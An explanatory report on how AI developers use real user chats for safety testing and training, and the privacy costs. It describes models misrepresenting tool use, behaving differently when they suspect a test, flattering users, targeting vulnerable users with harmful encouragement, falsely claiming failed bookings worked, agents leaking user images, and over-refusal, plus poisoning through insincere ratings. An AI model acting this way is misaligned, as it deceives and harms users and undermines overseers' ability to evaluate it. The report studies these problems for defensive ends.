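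Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about tool use. OpenAI uses the proportion of bad replies to forecast how often they will occur after release, and can later compare the forecast with the real rate. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

OpenAI compared these forecasts with its existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, and the older tests in 7. Both methods used real users' prompts, so the improvement came from replaying ordinary conversations in their normal proportions.

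The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, which is still useful. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many of the rates had hardly changed. In the 11 categories where the rate had changed substantially, the simulation did better than this assumption in 8.

It also detected a failure that a test-writer would probably not have imagined. GPT-5.1 had begun using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. When OpenAI later simulated that model's release, an automatic audit found this "calculator hacking", so the test would have caught it before the public did. A later simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do it 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated system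 and the real one.

Realistic conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would look safer than it is. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify material as real use or an evaluation, the model labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% in every group of traditional tests. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or instructions to produce a file called "solution.py".

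OpenAI also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about who might be overseeing it. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, but in 62% of tests designed to reveal scheming. The low rate in simulations removes one important reason to expect the model to behave differently after release, though it doesn't prove that the model would behave identically.

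The method works only for failures that are reasonably common. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, so the company still needs deliberately difficult tests for rare catastrophes. The simulation also leaves out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who have opted out of training, so opting out removes a user's conversations from these safety tests as well as from the training data.

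Outside researchers can get some of the benefit from volunteers' chats. Sheahan and Carroll (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026) replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with recent OpenAI models. Their estimates of misalignment rates were usually within about a factor of three of the rates in real use, even though the chats were two to three years old. The estimates were much less accurate for failures related to agents, which are mostly absent from WildChat. OpenAI's tests of coding agents used 120,000 sessions from its employees instead of consumers' data.

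### Detecting abuse and distress

False alarms are a serious problem for safety classifiers because most conversations are harmless. Suppose one chat in 1,000 comes from a user in serious distress. In a million chats, a classifier that detects 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 950 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the false alerts to 999.

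Anthropic's claim that training classifiers on users' chats can reduce false flags is plausible, because real conversations include harmless messages that sound dangerous, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose or a commuter's complaint that the trains are killing him. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a comparison of classifiers trained with and without real conversations.

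Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on 186,000 pieces of WildChat feedback and noticed that users often complained when a chatbot rightly refused a dangerous request. They used another language model to find 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the data, and corrected the labels. With these corrections, the reward model scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer in 90.4% of test cases, compared with 28.5% without them.

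The corrections reduced the reward model's preference for helpful answers to harmless requests from 97.0% to 72.0%, so a chatbot trained on its scores might refuse too much. Small labelling decisions can evidently shift the boundary between safe and unsafe replies far in either direction.

Praise can be misleading too. Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. A person in crisis may also welcome a reply that makes the situation worse. Clinicians and safety staff therefore have to decide what counts as a good reply, even when the examples come from users.

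OpenAI's simulations track failures related to mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The graders are general-purpose models that follow written instructions, so grading need not involve training a new classifier on chats. Staff can use real conversations to find where those instructions fail and then rewrite them.

### Which benefits require training on chats

Anthropic has shown that a company can learn from conversations and then train on other data. To study how people ask Claude for personal guidance, it sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. It looked for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, spoke frankly and praised ideas in proportion to their merit, according to the company's description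 quoted on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2026).

The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships accounted for the most cases because people asked about them often. Anthropic identified the situations in which Claude tended to be sycophantic and created synthetic training conversations based on them. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it improved in other areas too. Other changes between the two models may have contributed to the improvement, but Anthropic could target the problem without training on the users' own words.

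Many of the safety benefits of real chats don't require training on them. A developer needs access to the chats to measure how often a model fails, discover unexpected failures and check a classifier's false alarms, but it can often correct the problems it finds with synthetic examples or answers written by experts. Staff don't necessarily have to read the chats individually either, since tools such as Anthropic's Clio summarise patterns across many conversations.

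Training on user conversations has a modest measured benefit. In Jin's rewriting experiment, about 70% of the improvement on real users' later chats came from training on people's requests, and about 30% came from their follow-ups. Developers could probably replace some of those requests with invented ones, given how well UltraFeedback worked without any user feedback. Follow-ups seem most valuable when they contain information the model could not have inferred, such as what a particular person wanted. These experiments used small models, and the large companies haven't published equivalent comparisons for their best models.

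The training experiments also needed surprisingly few people. Jin and colleagues used follow-ups from 1,268 users, and Kleine Buening and colleagues used 14,000 conversations, all from people who had agreed to share them. This weakens the argument that companies need an opt-out default to train on feedback. Volunteers may be unrepresentative, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit a far larger and more varied group than WildChat's.

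The case for collecting chats on a huge scale is stronger for evaluation than for training. To find a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, a developer would have to replay tens of millions of ordinary chats or find a way to select the riskiest ones. Users might reasonably accept this testing but object to training. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT users that choice, because the "Improve the model for everyone" setting covers both.

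## How learning from users can make a model worse

Suppose Ruth's pharmacist had never warned her about ibuprofen. The chatbot's first answer would have seemed clear and reassuring, and she might have clicked thumbs-up, giving the developer an approving rating for advice that could cause serious bleeding. A rating shows what a user thinks of a reply when they read it, but whether the reply was good for them may depend on facts they learn later or never learn.

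Users' approval is usually a useful guide to quality. People dislike code that doesn't run, and they complain when a summary leaves out the main point. But training that pushes hard for approval causes problems, because a model can also earn it by flattering people or hiding its mistakes.

### Why stronger training can widen the gap

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens for one kind of bad reply, agreement with a user's false belief. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training a chatbot on a reward model's scores. Take a prompt in which the user is wrong, and sort the chatbot's possible replies into those that agree and those that correct the mistake. Under ideal training:

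new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of *e*^(*r*/*β*) for agreeing replies) / (average of *e*^(*r*/*β*) for correcting replies)

Here *r* is a reply's score, and a smaller *β* means training moves the chatbot further from its starting point. If the fraction is above 1, training makes the chatbot more sycophantic.

In an invented example, the chatbot starts out agreeing with users 20% of the time. Every reply that corrects the user scores 0. Of the agreeing replies, 95% score −0.1, but 5% are unusually charming and score 0.5. Agreeing replies average −0.07, so the reward model seems to favour honesty. With gentle training (*β* = 1), agreement falls to 19%. With strong training (*β* = 0.1), it rises to 66%, because the charming replies become much more common. A developer that checked only the gently trained version would conclude that its ratings discouraged sycophancy.

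The effect also depends on how often the chatbot agreed before training. If it had agreed in only one reply in 1,000, the same strong training would have raised that to about eight in 1,000. A model that already gives the correct answer almost every time is therefore harder to make worse.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a wrong suggested answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored all 128 with the reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers also had a chatbot write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one. Adding more candidates increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced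 it on the others.

The bias presumably comes from the people whose judgements trained the reward models. Raters may prefer a supportive reply even when they know it is wrong, or they may share the user's mistake. The second explanation would make users' own ratings especially risky, because someone who asks a question based on a false belief usually holds that belief, while an independent annotator might not. Shapira and colleagues offered this as a conjecture and did not test it.

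If people on both sides of a political argument prefer replies that agree with them, a reward model can learn to give high scores to replies that agree with whoever is asking. This problem is separate from selection bias and would remain even if nobody opted out and the users were a representative mix.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem when it updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

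By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

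A modest change in the weights of the reward signals can reverse which reply training rewards, even if the older signals still score the honest reply higher. Suppose the older signals score a flattering reply 0.3 points below an honest one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 points above. If the thumbs signal makes up 30% of the total score, the honest reply leads by 0.06 points. At 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.02.

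OpenAI's checks before release missed the effect. The model did well on the company's standard test sets, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but they were more worried about its tone and style. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model because of those users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call".

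The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it partly measured what the new signal rewarded. OpenAI judged the test by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a test whether or not its replies are good for people.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of default personalities. In its second account, published on 2 May, it promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, let volunteers try some models early, and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics look good.

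Neither account reports an experiment that removed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from training and left the other changes in place. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. The episode is strong evidence that a major company can release a sycophantic model after checking what users think of it, but weaker evidence about how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

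### Training on simulated users

Researchers had already produced more extreme behaviour in the laboratory. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama 3 model on ratings from users simulated by language models. In each round, the model talked to these users, and training made the replies they approved of more likely and the others less likely. The next round began with the updated model.

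The researchers chose four settings in which they expected approval and interests to conflict:

| Setting | What the simulated user did | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Described a temptation, such as drug use | Encourage it |
| Booking | Asked for a booking that the software failed to make | Claim that it had worked, or discourage the trip |
| Advice | Asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Play down the consequences |
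| Politics | Asked a question that revealed their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model had behaved well in almost all of these conversations, apart from some of the advice. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

At first, every simulated user rated the model's bad behaviour highly. That is unrealistic in the therapy setting, since many people would object if a chatbot encouraged their drug habit. So the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users approve of harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

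The model could treat users differently because each conversation included details about the user's character. Encouraging everyone would have earned bad ratings from 98% of users, and encouraging nobody would have lost good ratings from the other 2%, so encouraging only that 2% earned the most approval. In the main version, the vulnerable users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result was the same without that hint.

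Paid annotators are somewhat safer in this respect, because the chatbot usually knows nothing about the annotator judging its reply. A user's conversation often reveals their age, mood and beliefs, and a memory feature can add details from months of earlier chats.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. They first mixed in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training examples. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which had often failed to detect the problem. A developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the safety data had worked.

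The second safeguard used another language model to remove conversations with harmful replies before training. This helped in some settings, but the model could still learn bad behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had worked. Instead, it learned to question whether the user really wanted to travel, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York. This is harder to detect than a false booking confirmation, which the traveller will eventually discover.

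Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the text nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

These experiments show what training on approval can produce, but not how often it happens in practice. The researchers designed the simulated users and acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic. They also trained on approval until it stopped rising, whereas OpenAI combines ratings with other signals. However, the effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one about three times as large as the Llama model.

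### Later experiments

No study appears to have repeated the 2% result with real users, since doing so would mean knowingly exposing vulnerable people to a manipulative chatbot. In a related experiment on persuasion, El and Zou (*Moloch's Bargain*, 2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between pairs of these messages and explained their choices.

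In the method shown below, the researchers trained each model to write the messages that most of the audience had preferred and to predict the audience's comments. Another language model checked new messages for five problems, and the table gives the percentage with each problem before and after training.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
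| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Problems became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons across this method and a simpler one, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. But most of the increases were small, and Llama produced less disinformation in social media posts with both methods.

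Bad behaviour also sometimes increased with little gain in approval. After training, Qwen's sales pitches were only about half a percentage point more likely to beat the original model's, but a larger share of them misrepresented the product. Llama's pitches improved more, and real people preferred the trained version in 56% of 925 comparisons.

The results support the general concern that rewarding approval can encourage dishonesty. But an audience choosing between two advertisements is quite different from a person confiding in a chatbot, and El and Zou didn't test whether the models would single out vulnerable people.

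### What users approved of in real conversations

Better evidence about real users comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their own value judgements, or leading them to act against their values.

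One Claude model removed conversations where this was very unlikely, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, over 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's. The researchers then used Anthropic's Clio tool to summarise groups of similar conversations.

The study mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what someone does afterwards. In severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of a conspiracy or had a divine identity, called their partners abusive, or wrote messages that users seemed to send unchanged. Users had usually asked for these replies and seldom resisted them. The danger therefore came mostly from Claude complying too readily, rather than from it pushing users towards things they didn't want.

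To learn what users thought of such conversations, the researchers analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations. The table draws on both samples, using rates from Anthropic's summary. The ratings columns compare the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for all rated conversations.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential, all conversations | Ratings when potential was moderate or severe | Ratings when there were signs that distortion had happened |
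|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

The last column shows that ratings can reveal harm when users notice it. Some people sent a message that Claude had written for them, regretted it, and came back to say so, and their ratings reflected that regret. People who had adopted a false belief still thought it was true, so their ratings remained favourable. Training on those ratings would reward replies that mislead people without their noticing.

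Even when a user regrets acting on a response, the developer can learn of it only if the user returns. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a well-written break-up message, sends it and loses a friend may never reopen the chat, which leaves the developer with only the thumbs-up.

Severe cases were rare, but at that rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. They also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users rated, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was the models, the users or the kinds of conversation people chose to rate.

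The finding about approval calls for caution because the ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. People who click a rating may also differ from those who don't. Letting a chatbot decide something is also not always bad. A tired parent who asks for a firm email to the school, likes it and sends it may have got what they wanted. The study counts such a request as a problem only if it involves values and the user hands over much of the decision, but that is hard for a classifier to judge from one transcript.

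Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model gave higher scores to disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts to elicit such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and kept the one that scored highest with a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing from more replies did not much change how often the chosen reply was disempowering. This reward model was therefore less biased than users' raw ratings would suggest, but it did not correct the problem. The result is approximate because the grader was inconsistent and sometimes passed a reply just for adding a phrase such as "but you know best".

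### Poisoning through ratings

An attacker could also use insincere ratings to teach a model something false, a form of data poisoning. The attacker can't write the chatbot's replies, but can lead it to make a particular statement and then rate that reply highly. If the developer trains on that rating, the statement may start to appear in other people's conversations.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of poisoned ratings on small open models by mixing them with ordinary ones. In one test, 200 of the 2,000 training examples promoted a false description of an invented animal. After training, the model chose that description in 65% of two-choice questions, up from 5%. Its score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a routine check would have missed the attack.

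The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share of the data. With invented financial news, adding 100 poisoned examples to 10,000 ordinary ones raised how often the model chose the false story from 34% to 73%. The researchers suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and do little to cancel them. If so, collecting more honest feedback would do little to prevent the attack.

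The attack was much less effective when the model had to answer in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the false facts appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure programming was easier to teach. With 10% of the data poisoned, the model skipped a standard security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favour a behaviour it has already learned than to replace its knowledge with a new claim.

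A large company's chatbot would probably be harder to poison. The company can filter its ratings, combine them with other signals and test the model before release, and Hillel and colleagues could not examine those protections. Even in their most diluted test, the attacker supplied about 1% of the ratings, whereas an attacker who submitted 100 of a company's 100 million ratings would supply one in a million. Most of their experiments also used a method that learns from single ratings, and the effect was much weaker when they switched to direct preference optimization.

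An attacker has no reason to opt out of training and can open new accounts. Opt-outs by other users could therefore slightly increase the share of malicious feedback in the data, although the number of poisoned ratings would stay the same.

### When a model learns from a lopsided audience

Sincere ratings can also pull a model towards the politics of its users. In an earlier experiment on which chatbot people choose, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick xAI's Grok, and Democrats were more likely to pick Claude. If each company trained on its own users' approval, the models could drift apart and then attract even more one-sided audiences. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this training.

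Researchers made two copies of each of three open models. One copy learned from simulated feedback that was 90% Democratic and 10% Republican, and the other learned from the reverse, with the feedback in both cases based on real survey answers. The researchers asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties disagree. The copies chose different answers to 41% of the questions for a small Qwen model, 21% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B.

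Some of these differences may be random, since the researchers didn't train two copies on the same feedback for comparison. But on average, the differences followed the parties' views in all five training runs for each model. The Qwen copies' answers also differed on subjects that the researchers had left out of training, so the feedback had affected answers beyond the subjects it covered.

The 90/10 split was a deliberate stress test, and no company's audience is known to be that uneven. The experiment adds to the concern about sycophancy because it shows that even a model that never learns a user's politics can come to reflect the views of its typical customer. A model that does learn a user's politics can adapt to each person instead. In a further test, Törnberg and colleagues trained models on balanced feedback labelled with each user's party. Mistral-7B then gave Democrats and Republicans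 different answers to about a fifth of new questions, while Qwen hardly changed.

### What developers could do

Developers can use conversations to find problems without rewarding the model for user approval. Anthropic did something close to this when it used synthetic conversations to correct the sycophancy it had found in real chats, and the results were encouraging.

A company that tests ten versions of a model and releases the one with the most thumbs-up ratings is selecting for approval, even if it doesn't train on those ratings. This selection is weaker than training on millions of ratings, but Shapira and colleagues show that picking the highest-scoring candidate can increase sycophancy on its own. The evaluation needs to measure something other than approval, such as whether the chatbot corrects a false belief or changes people's decisions in harmful ways. *Evaluating Language Models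 for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments of the second kind, in which people in the United States, Britain and India talked to a model about public policy, finance or health. The researchers measured changes in their beliefs and behaviour, as well as the model's use of manipulative tactics.

OpenAI has promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Claude's ratings offer some support for this, since they were lower when users had come to regret what they did. Sharma and colleagues also recommend training on long-term outcomes. But neither company has published an experiment showing that this works, and the people who kept their false beliefs would probably still be satisfied a month later. A chatbot might also score very well on long-term satisfaction by making someone dependent on it. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten turns and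 saw no significant increase in harm, but their training was too unstable to settle the question.

Developers could instead reduce the reward for sycophancy directly. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty for agreeing that stops training from making agreement more common. In the invented example with strong training, that penalty is about 0.2 points and would keep agreement at its original 20% instead of letting it rise to 66%. They did not train a model with this penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a program chose among several replies.

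The penalty is hard to apply because it should cover only agreement with false beliefs, and the developer needs a way to recognise them. Ruth was right about ibuprofen, and a chatbot penalised for agreeing with her would learn to defend its mistakes. The method suits questions with known answers much better than a dispute between partners, where the chatbot hears only one side.

Having independent annotators judge the replies should help if users' own beliefs are the main source of bias. Shapira and colleagues predict that this reduces sycophancy, but the prediction still needs a direct test. Using annotators also gives up the main advantage of users' feedback, which is that users know what they wanted.

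Pooling feedback looks like a promising way to counter the effects of one-sided audiences. Törnberg and colleagues replaced increasing shares of each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole survey population. The two copies of the model disagreed on 31.9% of questions with no pooling, 16.9% with half pooling and 3.8% with full pooling. However, they ran each condition only once, on a very small model. Rival companies may be unwilling to share their feedback, although a single company could give more weight to its underrepresented users. Pooling makes models more alike but not necessarily more accurate, and it wouldn't stop a model from flattering everyone.

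A company could make poisoning harder by limiting how many ratings it uses from one account, especially on the same subject. If the number of poisoned ratings matters most, a limit of one per account would mean an attacker had to create 100 accounts to get 100 ratings used. Hillel and colleagues did not test such a limit, and it would not help when users sincerely approve of bad advice. The company would also have to apply the limit before de-identifying the data, because once the ratings are separated from the accounts, it can't distinguish 100 people from one person who clicked 100 times.

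## What it costs users in privacy

An independent annotator has to read the whole conversation to spot a flattering reply, and conversations often contain things people wouldn't tell a stranger. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) measures how often people disclose such things in WildChat, a public collection of volunteers' chats with ChatGPT's models.

### What people tell chatbots

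The researchers sampled 5,000 English conversations, only one from each internet address so that a few heavy users would not dominate. They used a commercial Microsoft tool to detect identifiers such as names, addresses and account numbers. Because a chat can be sensitive without naming anyone, they also had GPT-4 label each one by task and topic. They checked 20 examples of each topic label by hand and dropped one label that was too often wrong. The rest were right 87% of the time on average.

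The tool found identifiers in more than 70% of users' queries, even though WildChat's creators had already tried to remove them. Almost 15% of queries mentioned a sensitive subject, such as sexual preferences or drug use. About 4% of the conversations concerned health care.

The 70% figure overstates how often people revealed who they were. Most of the identifiers were names of people or organisations, and many users were writing fiction, so some of the names belonged to invented characters. The tool also labelled some fragments of code as web addresses. But in the rarer categories the researchers checked, such as email and street addresses, nearly all the labels were correct, and many of the details belonged to real people. None of the strings labelled as international bank account numbers were account numbers, but most were access tokens, which work like passwords for software.

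People often disclose personal details while thinking about something else. The tool found identifiers in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. One user pasted in a recommendation letter that included a student's marks, and another pasted in a work email containing a negotiated figure. Neither the student nor Ruth's pharmacist can opt out of training, because only the account holder controls that setting.

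WildChat may not be typical. It didn't require an account, so it may have attracted people who feared that OpenAI would ban them for what they wrote. But all its users had agreed to share their chats, which should have made some of them more careful. Chatterji and colleagues' 2025 study of ChatGPT has newer figures, although it counted topics, not identifiers. It classified 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. People were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week, so that share amounts to roughly 340 million messages a week.

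### Where a chat can leak

A company may hold the same chat in several places. Turning off training protects it in only some of them.

| Where the chat is | How it could reach someone else | What refusing training changes |
|---|---|---|
| The company's logs | A break-in, a software fault, a court order or a dishonest employee | Little at OpenAI; at Anthropic, it avoids the copy kept for up to five years |
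| Notes kept by a memory feature | The chatbot brings them up in front of someone else | Nothing, because memory has its own setting |
| A reviewer's screen | The reviewer recognises the person or copies the text | It ends review for training, but not for safety or legal reasons |
| The training dataset | Staff or AI agents mishandle the data | It keeps new chats out, apart from exceptions such as rated chats |
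| The model's weights | Someone gets the model to repeat memorized text | It keeps new chats out, but doesn't alter finished models |

Logs can leak even if a company never trains on them. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database of more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories, open to the internet. In March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Opting out of training would not have prevented either leak.

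Training indirectly adds to the storage risk, because a company that wants to train on chats has a reason to keep them longer. Someone who broke into Anthropic's servers in the fourth year of its five-year retention period could steal chats that the company would otherwise have deleted if their owners had asked. De-identification would reduce the damage to the extent that it worked.

Memory features add to the risk. Their notes can be more revealing than any single chat because they combine facts the user mentioned months apart. According to Columbia Journalism Review, researchers found that users have less control over what chatbots store about them than the companies had promised.

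### The people who read ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI uses contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies, work it internally calls Project Lily. The contractors can read whole conversations. Cox, who revealed the project in September 2026, had seen leaked documents and some of the real prompts, which included sensitive personal information. According to the documents, the contractors train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as if it were human.

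Reviewers are well suited to judging sycophancy because they aren't the ones being flattered. People who worry about both sycophancy and privacy therefore face a conflict, at least when OpenAI has reviewers read private chats. OpenAI could reduce this conflict by using chats from volunteers, or by having contractors review invented conversations based on patterns in the real ones, as Anthropic did for relationship advice.

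Reviewers don't see usernames, but Constantin reported that they can see a summary of the user's ChatGPT memories above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live. This weakens de-identification. If Ruth asks ChatGPT to shorten a cover letter that reveals very little about her, the summary above her request could still mention an island, a veterinary practice and a blood thinner.

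OpenAI says that its Privacy Filter removes personal information before reviewers see a prompt, but it acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through. In the model card for the public version, OpenAI (2026) says the filter may miss details such as uncommon names, initials, names that follow regional customs, and passwords in unfamiliar formats. The filter may also work less well in languages other than English. People whose names are rare in its training data could therefore get less protection than people with common names.

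The filter also deliberately leaves a lot of private information in place. OpenAI designed it to detect details that identify a person and to preserve context that has no strong link to an individual. A reviewer could therefore read about someone's abortion or debts in full, with only the names and contact details missing. That is reasonable if the reviewer needs those details to judge the advice. But many users who are told "we remove personal information" would assume that the filter removes much more than it does.

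Even the filter's 98% success rate on a standard test leaves a substantial risk in long chats. If a chat contains 20 personal details and the filter has an independent 2% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one survives is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

In practice, the misses probably cluster in certain chats, such as those with unusual names, so fewer chats would be affected but more details would be missed in each. The test data was also artificial. OpenAI reports that extra training raised the filter's F1 score from 54% to 96% on a different benchmark from a specialised domain. The F1 score combines the share of real details that the filter catches with the share of flagged passages that are real details. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version internally, which may do better than the public one, but it doesn't appear to have published an error rate for real ChatGPT conversations.

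Cox's publication, 404 Media, also asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI didn't answer before the story appeared, and afterwards pointed to a public help page. However, a person who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations.

According to Constantin, Anthropic said that its own reviewers see chats only from users who switch the setting on, and that it removes account identifiers first. But the setting was already on when Anthropic showed it to existing users, so they did not have to switch it on themselves.

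Neither report describes a reviewer who recognised a user or passed on what they had read. That is enough to reassure some people, because a stranger who doesn't know their name can do little with their secrets. Others would mind anyone reading their conversations, particularly if they had confided in a chatbot because it wasn't a person. An opt-out helps these users only if they know about the review.

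### How users' images ended up online

Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reported that OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images on image-hosting sites, at unlisted links. The images came from the company's training and testing systems, so a dataset can evidently leak even if no model has memorized anything in it. This was the first publicly known case of OpenAI's agents mishandling users' data.

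OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images that users had put into ChatGPT. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, quotes the company's incident page: "This is not an appropriate use of this data." OpenAI would not say when the agents had posted the images, but it said the leaks happened before it added new safeguards in response to the Hugging Face break-in. By the time it disclosed the leaks, most of the images were offline, and it was still trying to get the rest removed.

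OpenAI had de-identified the data, partly with a version of Privacy Filter. But the published filter processes only text, so it could not have detected a face, or a name on a photographed letter. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* does say that the company may use people's images and files to improve its models, depending on their settings. But someone who photographs a prescription to ask about the dose may not realise that this includes the photo.

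The company also said it can't link the images back to accounts. This makes it harder for a stranger to find out whose they are, but it presumably also means OpenAI can't warn the people affected. Users have no obvious way to find out whether one of the 53 images was theirs.

News reports described these users' consent differently. Mills wrote that their data was eligible for training because they "had not opted out", while Constantin wrote that the accounts "let OpenAI train on their data". Both phrases refer to the same setting, but "let" suggests that the users made a decision. Mills's wording is more accurate because the setting is on by default and some of these users may never have seen it.

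Refusing training would have protected these users, which makes this incident different from a leak of ordinary logs. It is the clearest public example of users being harmed because a company selected their data for training. Fifty-three images is a tiny number for a service with more than 900 million users, but OpenAI was still searching its records when it disclosed that number, and it expected the review to take months.

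### What a model can repeat

A model can also reveal a chat in its replies if training has stored the text in its weights. Most training text isn't stored. A model can learn how sentences about ibuprofen usually end from thousands of similar examples, without storing any one of them. But no general rule predicts the digits of a phone number, so the model can reduce its error on them only by storing the number.

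A random guess at a ten-digit number has a 1 in 10 billion chance of being right. If training raises the model's probability of writing each digit correctly to 90%, given the correct digits before it, the probability that it writes the whole number correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

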